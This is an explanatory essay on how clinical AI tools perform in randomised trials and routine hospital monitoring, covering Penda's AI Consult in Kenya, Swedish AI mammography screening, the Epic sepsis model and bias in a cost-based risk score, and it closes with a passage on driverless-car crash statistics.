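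From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from this rollout. The research team included Penda and OpenAI staff, and OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

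Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters evidently set a demanding standard, because they found a treatment error in around half of visits, while only about 4% of the patients Penda later reached by phone said they weren't feeling better.

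The physicians rating the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of physicians scored 0.22 for agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes the results noisier but shouldn't favour either group, because the raters were blinded. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping.

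Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% didn't respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What patients do after a visit is also a doubtful guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if physicians judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because many had received the drugs they wanted.

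The tool had little effect until Penda campaigned for clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved as the tool recorded in the other group, where it ran silently. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individuals and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which might have been due to chance, and 13% afterwards. The headline result therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and the campaign.

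The silent alerts also showed the risk of withholding a tool from a comparison group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool, while the software was logging red alerts that nobody could see. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

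### AI Consult in Kenya: no clear gain for patients

Four days after the rollout ended, a mostly different team began a trial designed around patient outcomes. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 of them to AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

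The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). On these raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI, but in the main analysis they were 23% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

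The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware, the numbers were 24 and 329. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw total makes the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

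| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, which also stops a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the total. Adjusting is the right approach here, and the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. A result that changes direction after adjustment also depends more on the model than one that doesn't.

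The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve failures across the whole range of primary care. If AI Consult cut failures by a quarter, a trial of this size would have had roughly a 30% chance of a statistically significant result. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

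The trial could also have missed rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalised or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's summary calls the tool "safe", but its discussion says the lack of a difference should not be treated as proof that care was equally safe with and without AI.

As in the rollout, experts preferred the AI group's notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the AI group's odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. But checks on specific treatments showed no such gain. Among feverish patients, for example, clinicians correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group. How clinicians handled high blood pressure and child malnutrition also showed no clear difference. Some of these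 comparisons involved few patients, but they raise the possibility that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Much of the potential benefit may therefore have been lost because clinicians did not fully follow the advice. But reviewing red alerts can't reveal errors that the model failed to flag. Korom and colleagues found three such errors among the safety reports from the rollout, one of which involved a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

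Several things could explain why better-rated decisions didn't clearly help patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Penda's standards were already fairly high, because it audits care regularly and had used simpler, rule-based reminders for years. Penda also offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the rollout and may have kept habits from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

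Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow signal drew her attention to his fast heart rate. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the boy might well have recovered from his cold within 14 days and counted as a success.

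The tool may be worth using for the savings alone. The model cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower with AI. Agweyu and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and they left out the costs of building and maintaining the system.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers at Lund University ran the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) to test whether AI could take over part of radiologists' work without putting women at risk. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

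Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report final results for about 106,000 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The number of interval cancers is a much better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because interval cancers are tumours that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

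The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior", or acceptably close to the old method, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The top of the interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

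The trial showed that screening with AI was no worse for interval cancers, but it did not show that AI reduces them, since a gap of 11 could easily be chance. Headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* therefore overstate the result. The result is still valuable because radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

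AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers, with no rise in the share of healthy women called back for further tests. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, a similar number in each should have had tumours. Most of the 76 extra cancers must therefore have had counterparts in the other group that were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of these will be found at a later screening, perhaps when they are harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would be needed to tell how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

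### Where the benefit gets lost

A trial in the English health service shows how an improvement at one step can disappear by the next. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. They randomised days at five hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays. Radiologists could see the AI's findings every day, so the days differed only in whether the software also reordered the queue.

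| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Doctors also diagnosed the cancers at similar stages. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. Saving 13 hours makes little difference when patients then wait weeks for a scan and a clinic appointment. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had a scan that soon.

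Before this trial, the evidence looked more promising. At one hospital trust, the time from X-ray to CT scan fall from 6 days to 3.6 after AI was introduced. But the trust had also reorganised its service extensively, so the AI may have contributed little or nothing. An earlier study by members of Woznitza's team suggests that reorganisation alone can shorten delays substantially. When staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

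The trial doesn't show whether AI helps radiologists to spot cancers, because the radiologists had the AI's findings throughout. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had marked it as abnormal. Reviewers looked at 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed and found nothing that needed action in most of them, so the longer waits don't show that radiologists should always defer to the software.

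In the MARS-ED trial, researchers showed emergency department doctors a machine-learning score of how likely each patient was to do badly. The score had an AUC of 0.84, at least as good as the doctors' intuition, but it changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score. An accurate prediction doesn't help a patient if the doctor already suspects the outcome or has no different treatment to offer.

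One trial of 60,893 hospital stays did find that patients lived longer. It tested CONCERN, a system that uses nurses' record-keeping patterns to estimate whether a patient is deteriorating. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and the software turns this pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole team, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. At any point in their stay, patients whose teams saw the score were about 36% less likely to die than patients receiving usual care (95% interval 22% to 47%), and their stays were shorter, according to Liu's summary for the website JournalFeed.

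That is a surprisingly large effect for a warning score, and other hospitals should try to repeat it before counting on a gain of that size. A plausible reason this score helped when the one in MARS-ED didn't is that it alerts doctors to a nurse's worry, which they often don't know about, while they can still act on it. Deaths are also far more common in hospital than in primary care, so a hospital trial has a better chance of detecting a change in them.

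### How long a trial result stays useful

A trial tests one version of a system in one setting. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of its software at four Swedish centres for a single round of screening, as radiologists noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Its finding that screening with the software was no worse than reading by two radiologists does not show how the software compares with usual practice in places where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Penda's clinics are urban, private and well equipped with computers. In a rural public clinic the tool might help more, because there are more errors to catch, or less, because staff have no time to type full notes for it to check.

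Short follow-up can miss harm that develops slowly. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on AI may lose some of their own skill. Korom and colleagues saw signs of the opposite over eleven weeks, as the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians seemed to be learning to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out, or at least learning to write notes that it would not flag. To find out which, researchers would have to switch the tool off and check how well clinicians manage without it.

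Software also changes faster than trials report. Woznitza and colleagues kept their software unchanged from July 2023 to December 2024 to make the comparison fair, and published in March 2026. MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results. The Kenyan trial was quicker, but still reported about a year after the last patient enrolled. Its paper describes the model as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, which can't be right for the whole trial, since enrolment began in April 2025 and Penda had been using GPT-4o since January. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the model was about two and a half years old by December 2026. OpenAI already had models that were better at medical questions when Korom and colleagues published their study in 2025.

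Some findings still apply after the AI model is updated. With a more accurate X-ray model, English patients would still join the same queue for CT scans, and Woznitza and colleagues argue that modest gains in accuracy would be unlikely to change their result. A newer language model might give Penda's clinicians better advice, but they wouldn't necessarily follow it. Figures that depend directly on the model, such as the 4% of red alerts with unsafe advice, are the most likely to go out of date.

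A health service can get newer evidence by randomising how it introduces software. Penda did this when it gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians first, and it could do the same with each major update. Another option is a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites switch to the new system one after another in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for such a trial in several hospitals. Managers may find this design easier to accept because every site eventually gets the software. But once every site has it, there is no comparison group for detecting harms that take years to develop.

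## Routine monitoring of clinical AI in hospitals

A hospital may use AI software for years after a trial ends, with new patients, scanners and software versions. Routine monitoring means checking that the software still works there. Most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once they are in use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, and health systems rarely pay for re-evaluation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in health care had a plan for monitoring after launch.

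### What a hospital can check

A hospital can monitor a model's input data, the scores it produces, how often clinicians agree with it, and what later happens to patients.

| Check | When the answer arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or missing blood tests | Within hours or days | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Outputs, such as the share of scans flagged | Within hours or days | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
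| Agreement with clinicians | Once the clinician has written a report | Mistakes that the clinician and the model share |
| Outcomes | Days for sepsis, up to years for cancer | Illness that nobody tests for |

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains why the quick checks are indirect. An input check compares a model's recent inputs with those from a reference period and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. This catches a change in the mix of patients, for example when a hospital applies a model built on elderly patients to younger ones. It can't catch a change in the link between the inputs and the patient's true condition, for example when a new guideline leads doctors to change the diagnosis they give for the same test results. An alarm also doesn't always mean the model is performing worse, because it may work just as well on the younger patients.

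Outcomes are a more direct measure, but they take time to build up. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases in a quarter and its model normally catches 60% of them. If the true share falls to 50%, that quarter's cases give the hospital only about an even chance of detecting a statistically clear drop. Outcomes also reflect any treatment the model prompted, as Ansari, Baur and Admon's *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out.

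### Epic's sepsis model

Epic supplies electronic patient records to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Their published figures give this table:

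| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, far below the figures Epic had reported. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases themselves. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

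Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection and prescribed them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models for several purposes did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that results varied a lot between hospitals.

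In 2022, Epic released a new version that addressed several of these criticisms and that each hospital could retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

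Hospitals still need to check the new model locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that window, and these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

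Another difficulty is that the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could count as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new model's launch. They did not design the study to measure whether the model saved lives.

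Two silent tests in Massachusetts, in which staff did not see the scores, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the test method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Across three established definitions of sepsis, applied to the same visits, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and these visits were easy to classify, which raised the overall AUC.

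*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test, which covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system and used the version that Epic supplies without local training. When the researchers judged each stay once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The hourly figure is closer to what nurses and doctors experience, because an alert matters when it appears.

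Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later one just before the patient developed sepsis. Muting might do less damage with a locally trained model, but a hospital should test muting on its own records first.

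The findings have also spread slowly. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The Michigan results had been public for four years by then, and the replacement had been available for about three.

### Health spending as a stand-in for need

In the sepsis case, researchers could expose the fault by comparing predictions with outcomes. The same comparison would not have exposed the fault in a commercial risk score that US health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

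Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually full data from one large academic hospital, covering the risk scores, bills, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until this gap closed. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

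The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its makers treated as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. In the hospital's data, average spending works out to about $4,400 per chronic condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

Now suppose the hospital had monitored the score carefully. With R for the score and Y for an outcome, the natural test for racial bias is whether

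average Y among White patients with score R = average Y among Black patients with score R.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. However, their numbers of chronic conditions differed. A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs every month, separately by race, would therefore have concluded that the score was fair, and more data would have made it more confident. Monitoring for drift would also have missed the fault, because it had been there from the beginning.

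Predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since sicker people tend to cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this kind of bias especially dangerous because it "can arise from reasonable choices". One safeguard is to monitor at least one outcome that the model was not built to predict, such as later diagnoses or test results. The hospital in this case already had those data.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. That figure measures which patients the new score would select, not whether they became healthier.

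### Drift and retraining

Recent evidence suggests that the speed of drift varies greatly. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's accuracy weekly for more than five months and found no drift. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* covered a longer period, using records from Hong Kong's public hospitals. The researchers trained a model on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The AUC for predicting death was 0.85 with data from 2008, only slightly below the 0.88 with data from 2017. Data from 2013 gave a slightly higher AUC than data from 2017.

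Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found substantial drift when they tested a model that predicts at triage which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They trained it on visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then followed 455,496 later visits quarter by quarter to 2023, a period that included the pandemic.

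The AUC can miss drift because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every patient's risk doubles, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a score of 10% now means a risk of 20%. A hospital that treats only patients who score above 15% would leave those patients untreated. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting kidney injury in which, over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well while their calibration got worse.

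Retraining mostly helps with calibration. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none. The average gap between predicted and observed admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points without. That could matter to a manager who adds up the predictions to plan beds, but much less to someone who only needs to know which children are most likely to be admitted. The researchers replayed past records, so no staff acted on the predictions, and the study could not measure the feedback that can distort a retrained model once staff act on its predictions.

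Some models need no updating when a new hospital starts using them. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis and its complications after abdominal surgery, describes one model that improved after local adaptation and another whose performance stayed fairly stable without it. Updating can cause what Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns from new patients but gets worse at recognising older patterns, such as a rare disease. A hospital can check for this by testing the updated model on old cases before switching to it.

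Upgrades can cause the most abrupt changes. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast-screening site that installed a routine software update on its mammography machines. The AI tool that read the images had not changed, but it was sensitive to small differences in contrast and processing, and it began to recommend recalling nearly half of all women, three times as many as before. The team noticed the problem from the tool's outputs alone, long before any cancer outcomes could have revealed it. They set a new threshold for the updated machines, and the recall rate returned to normal while the tool still detected cancers well.

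In the college's other example, the maker updated the AI itself, a tool that measures lung nodules. Staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. Such a comparison is quick and needs no outcome data, but it can't show which version is right.

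### Stanford's method for monitoring without the true answer

A radiology department often learns too late whether a scan result was correct. Researchers at Stanford University have developed a method that warns of possible errors while the radiologist is still looking at the scan. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, explain how it works with a product that detects bleeding in the brain:

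1. Developers train five smaller models, each with a different design, to detect bleeding on scans that have known answers.
2. When a new scan arrives, the hospital's main product and the five smaller models each give an answer.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the main product, from 0% to 100%.
4. The radiologist sees this figure next to the product's answer. If agreement is low, they can look more closely or ask a colleague.

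The hospital doesn't need access to the product's inner workings, which makers usually keep secret. Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the product reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy at every base rate of bleeds they considered. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped somewhat if bleeds were common. If bleeds were rare, almost all the negative answers were already correct, and false alarms often outweighed the gain, so each department has to set its own threshold for a warning.

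The method detects doubt about a single scan. A fall in average agreement between the main product and the smaller models over several weeks could also be a sign of drift, caused for example by a new scanner, but someone would still have to find out which had got worse.

The method's main weakness is that the models can all miss the same bleed. Suppose the main product and each of the five smaller models miss 10% of bleeds. If their errors were unrelated, all six would miss the same bleed in one case in a million. But if the missed 10% are bleeds too faint for any of them to detect, all six miss one bleed in ten, and the radiologist sees 100% agreement each time. Real models fall between these extremes. Fang and colleagues found that the method mostly failed on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very subtle bleeds, so the radiologist may not catch the error either.

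Performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data contained too few patients from some groups. A commercial product trained on similar data may well have the same gaps. The method doesn't need the correct answer for each new scan, but developers need labelled scans to build it, and a new set for every task. Labelling enough scans may be manageable, since the gains levelled off after about a quarter of the training data.

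### Advice from the Royal College of Radiologists

The college's guidance, published in March 2026, is for radiology and cancer departments in the UK. Each department should first list every AI device it uses, with its current version and installation date. UK regulations already require such a list for software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The department should then name someone to take responsibility for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

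The guidance divides monitoring into three parts: people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it handles every relevant scan promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). An invented case shows why the first two matter. A hospital's AI moves urgent head scans to the front of the queue, but it was designed only for adults. A radiographer sees a brain bleed on a child's scan and says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it, and the child waits several hours. An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would not have found this problem.

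To check accuracy, the college suggests starting in "shadow mode", where the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. Its example is a tool for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Auditors compare the AI's findings with radiologists' reports, and experts review the disagreements. If there are 100 confirmed cases and the AI flagged five that the reports had missed, the "enhanced detection rate" is 5%. The department repeats the audit after launch and then at intervals.

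Disagreement between the AI and radiologists can be an early warning. If it rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the college says, the department might review the affected cases and monitor more closely. The college leaves the size of the audit to each department, but the size affects whether such a rise is meaningful. A rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance if each audit covers 100 X-rays, while a rise from 15 to 40 in audits of 500 almost certainly isn't.

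Like Stanford's method, this audit can't detect mistakes that the AI and the radiologist share, because it counts an X-ray as clear if both call it clear. Having an expert re-read a small random sample of those X-rays would reveal some of the cases both missed. Once the tool is in use, a fall in disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has become more accurate, because radiologists may have started to defer to it. The college prefers to check the AI against laboratory results or the patient's final outcome where possible, but accepts that departments will sometimes have only the radiologist's report.

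### The dispute over who should monitor

Monitoring takes staff time, and hospitals and manufacturers in the US disagree about who should provide it. The FDA received more than 100 comments after its 2025 request for views on monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wants the agency to make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with requirements that range from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. It argues that hospitals can't easily find faults in systems whose workings they can't see, and that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, have neither the staff nor the money. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring.

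Manufacturers oppose a universal monitoring requirement. AdvaMed, an industry group, says quality rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association adds that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. It would reserve special requirements for unusual cases, such as models that learn continuously.

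The fact that a model is locked is a weak reason to monitor it less. The mammography tool had not changed when its recall rate tripled, and the kidney models lost their calibration because patients and care changed. The case for concentrating on high-risk devices is stronger, since a hospital with few staff can't audit everything. The Royal College also recommends matching the effort to the risk.

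But manufacturers can't do the monitoring alone either. The hospital holds the patients' records and knows when it has replaced a scanner. A manufacturer that looked only at pooled results for the sepsis model might not notice that one hospital needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. A manufacturer can, however, collect reports of a rare error from hundreds of hospitals, each of which may see it only once. In the UK, manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their devices after sale, and hospitals check local performance.

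Fang and colleagues propose that US policymakers consider requiring vendors to build monitoring tools into their products before they can be deployed, perhaps with oversight from a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. Hospitals would then not have to extract data from closed products themselves, though they would still need people to read the results and act on them.

*Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicians should have the central role in monitoring because they may notice subtle or unusual failures that automatic checks miss. Physicians are well placed to notice a strange recommendation for a patient. But no physician could have discovered the bias in the care-management score by looking at individual patients, because it showed up only when researchers compared thousands of them.

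Patients who wrote to the FDA asked for different measures. Andrea Downing, who runs the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. Hospitals and manufacturers rarely count these.

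## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety agency, whereas hospitals seldom count the harm their software causes. Crashes are also easier to record than missed diagnoses because a car's sensors register an impact whether or not anyone looks for one. Selective labels are therefore much less of a problem than in a hospital or a welfare office.

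The crash reports lack a comparison group. Nobody assigns trips at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so researchers have to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Published results differ largely because researchers estimate this benchmark in different ways.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers both driverless cars and cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver supervises. A company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger explain in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

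At first, NHTSA's order required companies to report any physical contact, however slight. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum amounts of property damage, close to the thresholds (typically $1,000) above which human drivers must report a crash to the police. NHTSA designed the order to find defects and enforce recalls. The order has never required companies to report how many miles they drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

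Teoh and colleagues had to clean the reports before they could use them. The 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents, partly because two companies often reported the same crash. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For 22%, the answer was yes or maybe.

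This judgment reverses the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars had 372 of the crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so counting all 372 would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher. But only 64 of the 372 passed the reasonable-person test, which gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate. Excluding the 39 "maybe" cases among those 64 makes Waymo's rate 88% lower.

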